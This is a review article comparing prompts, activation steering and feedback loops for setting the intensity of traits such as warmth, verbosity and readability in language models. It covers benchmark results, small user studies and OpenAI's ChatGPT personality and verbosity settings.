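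The comparison also favours Pre-Control. Its value function learned from the same reward model that scored the test, while the prompt had only a general description of each level. The prompt also asked for "a high-quality response" even when it requested a 2 for everything, so its instructions conflicted. Including examples of answers that the reward model had scored at each level in the prompt would have made the comparison fairer.

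Most of these qualities also differ from traits such as warmth. Few users want an answer of middling correctness, and a model can lower its correctness by making mistakes. Verbosity and complexity are closer to what a user might want to set. In one example, Pre-Control lowered both from 3 to 2 by turning a long list about backup power supplies into a short paragraph. The helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores also fell from 4 to 3, as requested.

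Generating 434 answers with Pre-Control took about 4.5 times as much processor time as prompting. The method is also limited by its value function, a small network that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is less accurate than the reward model it approximates. When the network predicts wrongly, the software steers the answer toward the wrong score.

### Feedback control

Engineers distinguish open-loop control, which applies a setting chosen in advance, from closed-loop control, which measures the result and corrects the setting. A heater that runs at a fixed power is open-loop, and one with a thermostat is closed-loop. PersonaDose is open-loop after calibration. Pre-Control is closed-loop, although it bases its corrections on a predicted score instead of a measured one.

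Robots are an easier case because quantities such as height can be measured at every moment. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. At each moment, the method subtracts the current value of such a quantity from the target and uses the difference to set new steering strengths. According to the paper, constant strengths often make the robot worse at its task because they do not respond to changes around it. In text, the warmth of a half-written letter is much less clear because the next sentence may change it, so text methods need a predictor or have to wait for the finished answer.

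*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies PID control, a standard industrial method that adds three terms to compute a correction: one proportional to the current gap, one to the accumulated past gaps (the integral) and one to the speed at which the gap is changing (the derivative). The proportional term alone tends to stop short of the target. For example, a heater whose power depends only on the gap never quite brings a cold room to the desired temperature, because at zero gap the heater would be off while the room still lost heat. The integral term removes the remaining gap but can cause overshoot, which the derivative term dampens.

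The paper proves that, under certain conditions, common steering methods behave like a proportional term and leave a gap of this kind. In its experiments, the gap levelled off above zero with the proportional term alone and settled near zero with all three terms. But this gap is between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and the corrections run from one layer to the next without using a judge's score. The method may move a model more fully towards one end of a trait, which is steerability, but it doesn't let a user request a particular score, such as 60.

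A continuous setting does not guarantee gradual control. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes DIRECTER, a method that adapts its steering strength in a loop. When the researchers raised its scaling factor, the change in the model's activations reached its maximum almost at once, so the factor worked like an on/off switch. The change grew smoothly when they steered more layers, so they made the loop adjust the number of layers. They did not measure how strongly the text expressed a trait.

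### Revising a prompt until the score is right

A feedback loop can also run entirely through text. The model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and the next prompt includes the score and a request for more or less of the trait. Each prompt is a fixed string, but the procedure is adjustable because the score determines what the next prompt contains. Experimenters don't need to know beforehand which wording produces a score of 60. They only need to know whether the last answer scored too high or too low, as long as the model responds to the request in the right direction.

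Reading difficulty is the usual test case because a formula can score it instantly. *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?* (2023) asked language models to rewrite texts at eight readability scores from 5 (very hard) to 95 (very easy). The rewrites came out in a sensible order of difficulty but missed the exact scores. Rewriting in two steps brought them closer to the hardest levels. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reviews later studies with similar results and argues that they measured the error of a single prompt but offered no way to remove it. The paper's own method is a feedback loop that combines several measures of difficulty and checks that a rewrite keeps the content, so that a model cannot make a text easier just by leaving things out.

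*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of such feedback. When an answer about diabetes scores above a school grade of 6.0, the software sends the model a new prompt with the measured grade, the limit and the cause, which may be long sentences, difficult words or both. The prompt tells the model to rewrite the whole answer, split sentences of more than ten words and add no new information. This loop only enforces a maximum, so an answer at grade 2 passes. To aim at grade 6, it would also need a prompt for answers that are too simple.

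Specific feedback probably matters a good deal. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had models revise ideas, code and mathematical solutions over 12-turn conversations. After the first few turns, vague requests to improve the work often brought no further gain or made correct answers wrong, while targeted requests reliably changed the intended quality, such as the novelty of an idea. The repeated prompts in the Pre-Control study were also vague. They included the model's previous answer and a request to address the question again, but not the answer's score. The results from prompting improved a lot in the second round, particularly for the lower targets, and then levelled off.

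However, Cheng and colleagues, who treat the user's messages in a dialogue as feedback to the model, found that models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks. They examined which levels a dialogue can reach and deliberately left open how to choose the best next prompt, so a different sequence of prompts might get better results.

The loop can revise a reusable prompt instead of a single answer. *Profile-LLM* (2025) repeatedly improves personality prompts using a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. It measures how effectively a prompt brings out a trait by the share of answers that express it. To aim at a middle level, the loop would have to prefer the prompt whose score is closest to the target. Even then, a score of 60% might come from a model that sounds strongly extraverted in 60% of its answers, rather than moderately extraverted in all of them.

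Revising each answer can catch a single reply that scores 83 when the user wanted 40, which PersonaDose cannot do. But the user has to wait for several answers to be generated and judged before seeing anything. If each attempt has a 30% chance of scoring close enough to the target, the loop needs 3.3 attempts on average. Revising a reusable prompt avoids this wait but needs many answers to test each candidate wording. With ten questions and three answers to each, as in the later PersonaDose calibrations, testing 13 wordings would take 390 answers, the same number as a full response curve for one trait, and might yield a good prompt for only one level.

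Some of a loop's success may also come from having several tries. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts at the original prompt would produce at least one acceptable answer 83% of the time, without any feedback. An experiment therefore has to compare the loop with generating the same number of answers from the original prompt and keeping the closest one.

A loop that stops when the judge gives a score of 60 will also have a small targeting error by construction. The judge will have misscored some of the accepted answers, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. The error is much more informative if the final answers are scored by a second judge or a group of human readers who took no part in the loop.

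## Direct comparisons of prompts and internal steering

Jin and colleagues did not compare their calibrated controller with graded prompts. Several benchmarks compare prompts with internal methods, but they measure how clearly a behaviour shows and how much the rest of the answer worsens, without setting a target intensity.

### AxBench and the results that followed

Many later studies build on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tests 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, on two Gemma 2 models. The model answers ordinary instructions while a prompt or a steering vector steers it toward the concept. A judge scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three.

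Another language model wrote one prompt per concept. For each vector, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, kept the best strength and tested it on five others. Prompts averaged 0.894, the best vector method 0.543 and ordinary difference vectors 0.239. The choice of concepts probably favored prompts. The concepts come from automatic labels for features inside the model, and Wu and colleagues say these labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, which makes prompting easier because a prompt can simply name the word.

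Newer methods have since overtaken prompts on this benchmark. The table gives scores for the part of it that the later studies share.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Best vector method in the original study | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer (a network that writes a vector from a description) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

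*Steer Like the LLM*, which introduced A-PSR, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changes them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token. A-PSR learns a vector for each layer and predicts from the activations how much of it to add at each token. It trains on the changes that successful prompts make, so it beat prompts by imitating them. Its lead on the larger model is small, and on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant than those from prompts.

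The same researchers also compared methods at equal coherence, which is fairer because a vector can always increase trait expression by making the text less readable. On three undesirable traits, including sycophancy, A-PSR scored 83.9 out of 100 on Qwen 2.5 7B and the prompt scored 71.6. On two Llama models, A-PSR scored only about a point higher than the prompt. Ordinary difference vectors scored between 29 and 35 on all three models.

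Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend another kind of vector that did badly in the original study. These vectors come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many separate features. With better feature selection, the vectors came close to the benchmark's LoRA score, but LoRA averaged only 0.615, so prompts still scored higher.

The newest comparison is less favourable to A-PSR. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 models of the same two sizes and measured a wider range of side effects, including losses in mathematics, general knowledge and safety. No activation method made the models express the concepts more clearly than the main prompt baseline did without doing more damage overall. This result depends on how the researchers combined the side effects into one number,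 and a developer whose product never does mathematics might weigh them differently.

### Exact wording is not intensity

SteerEval, Xu and colleagues' benchmark, helps explain why prompts do so well in these tests. It covers language features, sentiment and personality, and defines its targets at three levels of specificity. For autonomy, the target is an autonomous outlook at the first level, an emphasis on making one's own choices at the second, and the word "self-authored" at the third. Each domain has eight targets per level and 105 questions per target, for a total of 7,560 samples.

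The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 4. On Gemma 2 9B, prompts averaged 3.10 without examples and 3.12 with three. The best activation method, a trained vector called RePS, averaged 2.56. The next table splits these averages by level. In the table, PCA means a vector along the direction in which the activations vary most.

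| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt, three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| PCA vector | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| Difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

On targets that require a particular word or phrase, the two simple vectors did no better than an unsteered model. Without those targets, the difference vector averages 2.93 and the prompt without examples averages 3.09, so those targets account for most of the gap between them. The simple vectors failed in the same way on Qwen and Llama models, but there prompts with three examples did clearly better even for broad traits.

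Specificity in this benchmark refers to exact wording, not degree. Moderate warmth is a broad trait at a middling intensity, so the first column is the most relevant, and there the best vectors tie with the prompts. The model expressed broad traits more strongly with the vectors, averaging concept scores of 3.02 with the difference vector and 3.10 with RePS, compared with 2.66 with the prompt without examples. However, the vectors' lower relevance and fluency scores cancelled out that advantage. Bas and Novak similarly found that vectors matched prompts on personality traits but fell far behind on public figures.

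### Why the best score does not settle the matter

Xu and colleagues also chose the best strength for each vector and each target. This is a reasonable way to compare methods at their best, but it leaves out the rest of the response curve. A vector that raises enthusiasm gradually would get the same score as one that switches it on all at once if their best points were equally good.

The scoring also rewards full expression of a trait. Suppose a prompt can produce a warmth of 5 or 90 and nothing in between, while a vector can produce anything from 10 to 75 with equally good prose. The benchmark would score the prompt higher, but a developer who wants a warmth of 40 could only use the vector. AxBench and SteerEval also don't include prompts that ask for different degrees of a trait, so they don't test how well a prompt can control its strength.

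Yang and colleagues do better in one respect, since they test each adjustable method over a range of strengths. They also write that prompting lacks an explicit mechanism for continuous adjustment. Their experiment does not test how much this matters, because neither of its two prompting methods specifies how strongly to express the concept. Such a test would be difficult anyway, because the judge's scale has only one step between no expression and clear expression.

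Some researchers try to remove the need to choose a steering strength. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, point out that choosing it takes hundreds of sampled answers per vector and that the results are sensitive to the choice. They train the strength together with the direction and report better AxBench scores than ordinary trained vectors get. This is useful to someone who only wants a concept to appear, but someone who wants to adjust its intensity needs to measure how the results change with strength.

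### Steering summaries at many strengths

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested difference vectors at eleven strengths from −5 to 5. They steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability. Toxicity hardly changed until the strength reached about 2, probably because of safety training, and by then the text was badly degraded.

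To check their automatic measures, they had GPT-5-mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. Here are some of its average ratings, where a higher simplicity rating means an easier text.

| Strength | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Fluency | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

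At strengths between −1 and 0.5, the vector produced several distinct average levels of simplicity with little loss of fluency. This is better evidence of intermediate control than a single best score, although the averages don't show whether individual summaries were moderately simple. Raising the strength above 0.5 didn't make the summaries any simpler, and by 2 fluency had fallen by more than half.

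At high steering strengths, models first invented facts that suited the requested tone and then began to repeat themselves. Sentiment steering caused more invention than readability steering did. For example, one news article reported criticism of the airline Finnair for its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, a Llama model with a billion parameters falsely wrote in its summary that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers.

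For each property, the researchers also wrote prompts that encouraged it, discouraged it or stayed neutral. On the same small Llama model, the three sentiment prompts gave average scores of 0.27, −0.30 and −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, while scores with the vector ranged from −0.55 at a strength of −2 to 0.79 at 2. Steering was generally stronger than prompting on small models, but the two were about equal on larger ones. Prompts had almost no effect on quality. Because none of the prompts specified how strongly to express the property, the study cannot show whether graded prompts would have produced intermediate levels.

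### Using a prompt and a vector together

Braun and colleagues then combined the two methods, using an encouraging prompt at positive strengths and a discouraging one at negative strengths. On Gemma 3 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a strength of only 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for the vector alone. At the same strength, the combination generally damaged the text more than the vector alone, but it could reach a given effect at a lower strength. The researchers conclude that the combination offers the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths.

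*Steer Like the LLM* supports this with a test of formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections. Across four models, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 85.7% with prompts alone. Adding a single-layer version of the PSR method raised accuracy to between 83.2% and 93.1% but lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale.

Both results are about steerability, and how Braun's group combined the methods may make fine control harder. Their prompt changes abruptly when the strength crosses zero, and they report an especially large change in readability at that point. A developer who wants a text only slightly simpler than usual might find that no strength setting produces it. Using the same prompt at every strength would avoid the jump. For example, the prompt could ask for very simple language and a negative strength could reduce the effect. This may not work for every trait,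 since Frising and Balcells found that a vector could no longer make a model introverted once the prompt described an extravert.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Only two of the comparisons described so far tested both prompts and an internal method at a series of requested levels, and their results seem to conflict. In the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, prompts usually had a smaller targeting error than steering. In the 2026 study of Malleable Prompting, sliders had a slope of 0.61 and numeric prompts only 0.32. But the studies differ in almost every part of their design.

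| | Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | Malleable Prompting, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B | Qwen3-8B |
| Internal method | Vector added to the activations | Amplified effect of a phrase on token probabilities |
| Prompts | Phrases selected by testing on each model | Untested numbers, such as "formality: 2/7" |
| Strengths | Selected by the same testing | Evenly spaced from −10 to 10 |
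| Main measure | Targeting error | Slope of the judge's ratings |
| Meaning of the lowest level | The weakest degree of the trait | A strong push away from the trait |

Both results could be right, because amplifying a phrase during decoding may work better than a steering vector from 2023, and a steeper slope does not guarantee a smaller targeting error. The difference in models probably does not explain why prompts did better in 2024, since newer models generally follow instructions more closely, which should have helped the prompts in 2026.

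The choice of phrases probably matters most, since GPT-4's errors rose sharply for several traits when Zhou and colleagues used common degree words instead. Bare numbers could easily have the same weakness, since nobody had tested them on the model beforehand. The sliders' wider range, from strong suppression to strong amplification, must have contributed too.

A decisive experiment would test every method on the same model, traits and target scores, with the same number of judged answers for calibration. It would compare numeric prompts, selected phrases, prompt amplification and steering vectors, and preferably a fixed prompt combined with a vector. Some of the traits should be ones that models already show by default, such as warmth and clarity, because these have been hard to control with either prompts or internal steering. After calibration, the researchers would request scores such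 as 20, 35, 50 and 65 on new questions, and a different judge and some human readers would rate the answers. The researchers would need to count unreachable requests as misses and report coherence and the spread of individual scores.

Such an experiment might find that a continuous setting adds little by itself. If selected phrases gave ten evenly spaced levels from 5 to 95, the nearest level would be 2.5 points from a random request on average. PersonaDose, which has a continuous setting, missed its reachable targets by about 5 or 6 points. The phrases would miss by more than 2.5 points in practice, because their averages would also shift on new questions, but the gaps between levels would be a small part of the error. A strength setting would have a clearer advantage if phrases for the middle levels were hard to find, or if finding them took many more judged answers than fitting a curve.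 The experiment should therefore repeat the comparison with small and large numbers of judged answers for calibration, since a developer who can judge only 50 answers may need a different method from one who can judge 5,000.

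## User studies and deployed products

Someone writing an email seldom has a specific intensity in mind, such as a warmth of 60. They read a draft, find it too stiff and ask for a change. An adjustable control helps them only if they can tell what it does and it works better than typing "a bit less formal".

### Matching a target text

Zhang and colleagues tested Malleable Prompting, a system that turns phrases in a prompt into sliders and other widgets, in a user study with 12 people. They showed participants a finished text and asked them to reproduce it without editing the output by hand. Each participant used both the widgets and an ordinary chat window, in varying order, and Qwen3-8B wrote the text in both. Participants worked on an email in one interface and an explanation in the other, with 15 minutes for each. Each task had three target texts, and each target had four preferences,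 such as a formal tone, a manager as the reader or a plan in bullet points.

Texts made with the widgets met an average of 3.61 of the four preferences, compared with 3.31 for texts made in the chat window. If everyone completed all three versions, the widget texts met about 130 of 144 preferences and the chat texts met about 119. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but its true size is uncertain because only 12 people took part.

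The result is weak evidence about trait intensity, because the raters scored each preference as either 1 or 0. A text that should have been slightly formal but came out stiff could still get the point for formality. Some preferences, such as the intended reader, are not matters of degree, and for those the software replaced words in the prompt. The average therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sliders. The researchers also wrote the target texts with the help of the chat window and made sure both interfaces could reproduce them. This was fair to the chat window, but it excluded any text that only a strength setting could produce.

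The participants also rated both interfaces from 1 to 7.

| Question | Chat window | Malleable Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Conveying preferences | 4.75 | 6.00 |
| Adjusting outputs | 4.00 | 5.92 |
| Feeling in control | 4.08 | 6.25 |
| Discovering new preferences | 3.08 | 6.00 |
| Understanding how changes to the prompt affect the output | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Comparing versions | 3.08 | 6.58 |

Every difference except the first was significant. The largest were for comparing versions and understanding the effects of changes. The system has separate features for these tasks, a map of earlier drafts and highlights on the words that each widget influenced, and a chat window with the same features might have removed much of the difference. The participants could also see which interface was new, and the researchers had recruited them through social networks and word of mouth, so some may have judged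 the new interface generously.

Sliders made up 52% of the widgets people created but 86% of the adjustments they made afterwards. On average, people adjusted each slider 2.4 times and each on/off toggle about 0.5 times. About half of the sliders controlled tone.

People who keep moving a slider may enjoy the fine control or may keep missing what they want, and the interviews support both readings. Eleven of the 12 participants described moments when they couldn't convey a degree in words. One had asked the chat window for a shorter text and said, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." Another said that for a quality such as "professional" they had to try the slider's maximum before the middle positions meant anything. Each user has to repeat this calibration for each new slider. Eight participants preferred ordinary prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, but 11 preferred the widgets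 when style mattered most.

The slider in the study had seven discrete positions rather than a continuous range. They set the phrase's strength, λ, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, where 0 removes the phrase and 1 gives its ordinary effect. Four positions exaggerated the phrase, so a user who found the ordinary effect of "funny" slightly too strong had only one weaker setting, 0.5, short of removing it.

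### Three ways to set a preference

Zhang's participants had to work out what a slider position meant. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of sparing users that work. They built steering vectors that changed what a chatbot recommends rather than how it talks, for example from budget to luxury gifts or from touristy to hipster sights in Paris. They then had 14 people use the vectors through three interfaces.

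- SELECT has a slider that sets the steering strength directly.
- CALIBRATE shows pairs of answers with different strengths before the conversation, asks which one the user prefers, and uses the choices to find a strength.
- LEARN adjusts the strength during the conversation, according to how satisfied the user's messages sound.

Bo and colleagues designed CALIBRATE because the same number may mean different things to different people. A user who doesn't know what "40% luxury" looks like can still say which of two restaurants sounds better.

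LEARN uses sentiment to adjust the strength setting. After every message, a classifier estimates the probabilities that the message is negative or neutral, and the software calculates dissatisfaction as 0.75 times the first plus 0.25 times the second. It also compares the message with reference phrases such as "I want lower cost" to decide in which direction to change the setting. If a complaint about prices is 80% likely to be negative and 20% likely to be neutral, dissatisfaction is 0.65, and the chatbot shifts fairly far towards budget options. A contented message changes the strength much less. One weakness is that a user annoyed about something else, such as a wrong address, could also change the setting.

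Before the conversations, participants rated their own preferences from 1 (for example, strongly budget) to 10 (strongly luxury). Each person's target could therefore lie in the middle of the scale, which brings the design closer to testing controllability than the 1-or-0 scoring in the Malleable Prompting study. Participants then spent about five minutes with each of the three interfaces and with a chatbot without steering, doing a different task each time. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction, their sense of control and how likely they were to use each chatbot again.

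Bo and colleagues report that the steered chatbots matched people's stated preferences better than the chatbot without steering. No single interface suited everyone, and people's choices depended on how much they valued control, ease of use and transparency, which the three designs trade against one another. With SELECT, users decide for themselves but have to give a number. LEARN requires no effort from users but relies on a guess about them, so the researchers displayed its current estimate on the screen.

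Practice may explain part of the gain from steering, because all participants used the chatbot without steering first. The choice of model is another reason for caution. The study used Gemma 2 9B because it responds well to both prompts and steering. In an earlier simulation, where GPT-4o-mini played users with extreme price preferences, learned steering gave this model no significant advantage over an unsteered copy given the same complaints, so telling a capable model what was wrong with its last answer may often be enough without steering.

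### The settings OpenAI offers

ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in late 2025, according to *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a post by Simo, OpenAI's head of applications. OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API, which other companies' software uses to call them. The table lists the main settings that control manner.

| Setting | Options | Who can change it | OpenAI's account of how it works |
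|---|---|---|---|
| Base style and tone | Default and six named personalities | ChatGPT users | None, except for one retired personality |
| Warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, headers and lists | Less, default or more | ChatGPT users | None |
| Verbosity | Low, medium or high | Developers who use the API | None |
| Personality for a developer's own product | Any wording | Developers who use the API | A written prompt |

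OpenAI's six personalities (Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical) are categories, so a user can choose Friendly but can't set how friendly the model is. Their effect is also meant to vary. OpenAI warns on its help page that saved memories and custom instructions can weaken a personality's visible traits, and that a personality doesn't necessarily affect emails or code the user requests.

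The four traits in the second row are closer to graded control. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that OpenAI introduced them in December 2025, with one step up and one step down from the default for each trait. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes what each step should do, and the steps are not the same size. The upward step for emojis adds "slightly more" of them, while the downward step removes them from informational answers. The downward steps for warmth and enthusiasm are supposed to leave the length and completeness of an answer unchanged, which looks like an attempt to prevent side effects.

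Warmth and enthusiasm may not be separate in practice. The page illustrates each step with a sample answer about preparing for a job interview. The sample with less warmth and the sample with less enthusiasm both recommend researching the company, practising answers and sorting out logistics, in flat, impersonal sentences that few readers could tell apart. Two samples are weak evidence, but in experiments by Labroo and colleagues, prompts that named two traits worked worse than prompts that named one. A user who asks for a warmer and calmer answer is naming two traits.

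Verbosity is easier to check because anyone can count tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, a guide for developers, gives results for two requests to GPT-5 mini, with one run at each verbosity level.

| Request | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| Program that sorts a million numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

Token counts rose with the verbosity level for both tasks, but high verbosity used 2.3 times as many tokens as low for the poem and 4.1 times as many for the program. The program at the low level has only 14 lines of code, so the counts also seem to include reasoning that the user never sees. If so, the visible texts differ by more than these ratios. The guide describes the setting as a way to "hint" at the desired length, so a developer who needs 200 words still has to ask for that length.

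### What may lie behind a setting

A menu or slider may work by writing a prompt behind the scenes. *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, began with a complaint that low verbosity had no effect on GPT-5.1. One reply claims that the verbosity setting becomes a number on a scale from 1 to 10 in a hidden part of the model's prompt, with 1 for low, 2 for medium and 5 for high. The claim is unofficial and unconfirmed. If it is right, OpenAI controls verbosity with a graded prompt that it writes for developers, and it may have chosen the uneven numbers through calibration.

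OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* tells developers that they can get personalities like ChatGPT's by describing them in their prompts, and offers samples to adapt. The sample for an efficient assistant forbids opinions, emotional language, emojis and greetings. None of the samples asks for a trait to a stated degree. The guide also advises developers to test a personality before relying on it.

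OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best account of how a personality works in ChatGPT, though the personality it describes, Nerdy, no longer exists. It explains that OpenAI used a system prompt to request playful, enthusiastic language and also rewarded the model in training for following that style. The reward unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other answers.

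The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of these creatures increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Deleting a prompt ends its effect, but training that strengthens one setting can also change the model's behavior at all the others.

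### Settings that depend on a default

The options "more" and "less" are relative to the default. When OpenAI releases a new model, its default warmth may be different, and "less warm" may then produce an answer as warm as the old default. Users could get the previous level back only by trying the other options.

Some users notice when a chatbot's default style changes. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described ChatGPT using the f-word in a casual chat before the writer had used it himself. His colleagues and people on Reddit had noticed the same change. When OpenAI tested merging ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, one early user complained that the personality they had worked to create was gone, according to TechRadar's *'Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone'*. These are anecdotes, and they leave out people who didn't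 notice a change. They suggest that people quickly notice a conspicuous new habit, such as swearing, but they don't show whether anyone would notice a small rise in warmth.

The effect of a setting can also fade within one conversation. Simo acknowledged that personalities defined in custom instructions used to drift as a chat went on, and promised that GPT-5.1 would follow them more reliably. Leins and colleagues still found heavy drift in tests that included GPT-5.5, but they did not test ChatGPT's own settings.

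### How many steps people need

OpenAI deliberately offers only a few levels for each trait. Simo cites company research, without giving figures, that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to many settings, while power users want something more detailed. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* found the three options for each trait uninspiring and would have preferred sliders. When OpenAI first tested adjustable traits in November 2025, ChatGPT could offer to update the settings if it detected a preference in conversation, as SD Times' *OpenAI's latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models and capabilities* reported. This resembles LEARN, except that the user has to agree to the change.

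Users who want more than three options do not necessarily want a continuous scale. The participant who wanted a text cut to 50% and got 20% had an accuracy problem, which a reliable level near 50% would have solved. With accurate levels at 0, 50 and 100, the nearest level would be 12.5 points from a randomly chosen request on average. With seven evenly spaced levels, the average distance would be about 4 points. That is less than PersonaDose's average error, so more levels would help little until the levels themselves became more accurate.

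Variation between answers further limits the number of useful steps. In the 2024 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, which used selected phrases for ten levels, GPT-4's answers at any one level seem to have had a standard deviation of roughly one step for four of the five traits. If the scores follow a bell curve, an answer would outscore one from the level below only about 76% of the time, and one from two levels below about 92% of the time. A user who moved such a control by one step and read a single reply would often see no change, or a change in the wrong direction. By this estimate, a user could reliably tell apart at most about five levels from one reply. The estimate is rough because the answers were to different questions, and two answers to the same question might be easier to tell apart.

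Finer steps make more sense for a company that cares about the average tone of thousands of replies, where random variation mostly cancels out. They would also help developers design the menu that users choose from. A developer with a continuous strength setting can measure how the trait's intensity changes with the setting, then place five options at evenly spaced intensities. When the model changes, the developer can move the options so that "slightly warm" still produces the same warmth.
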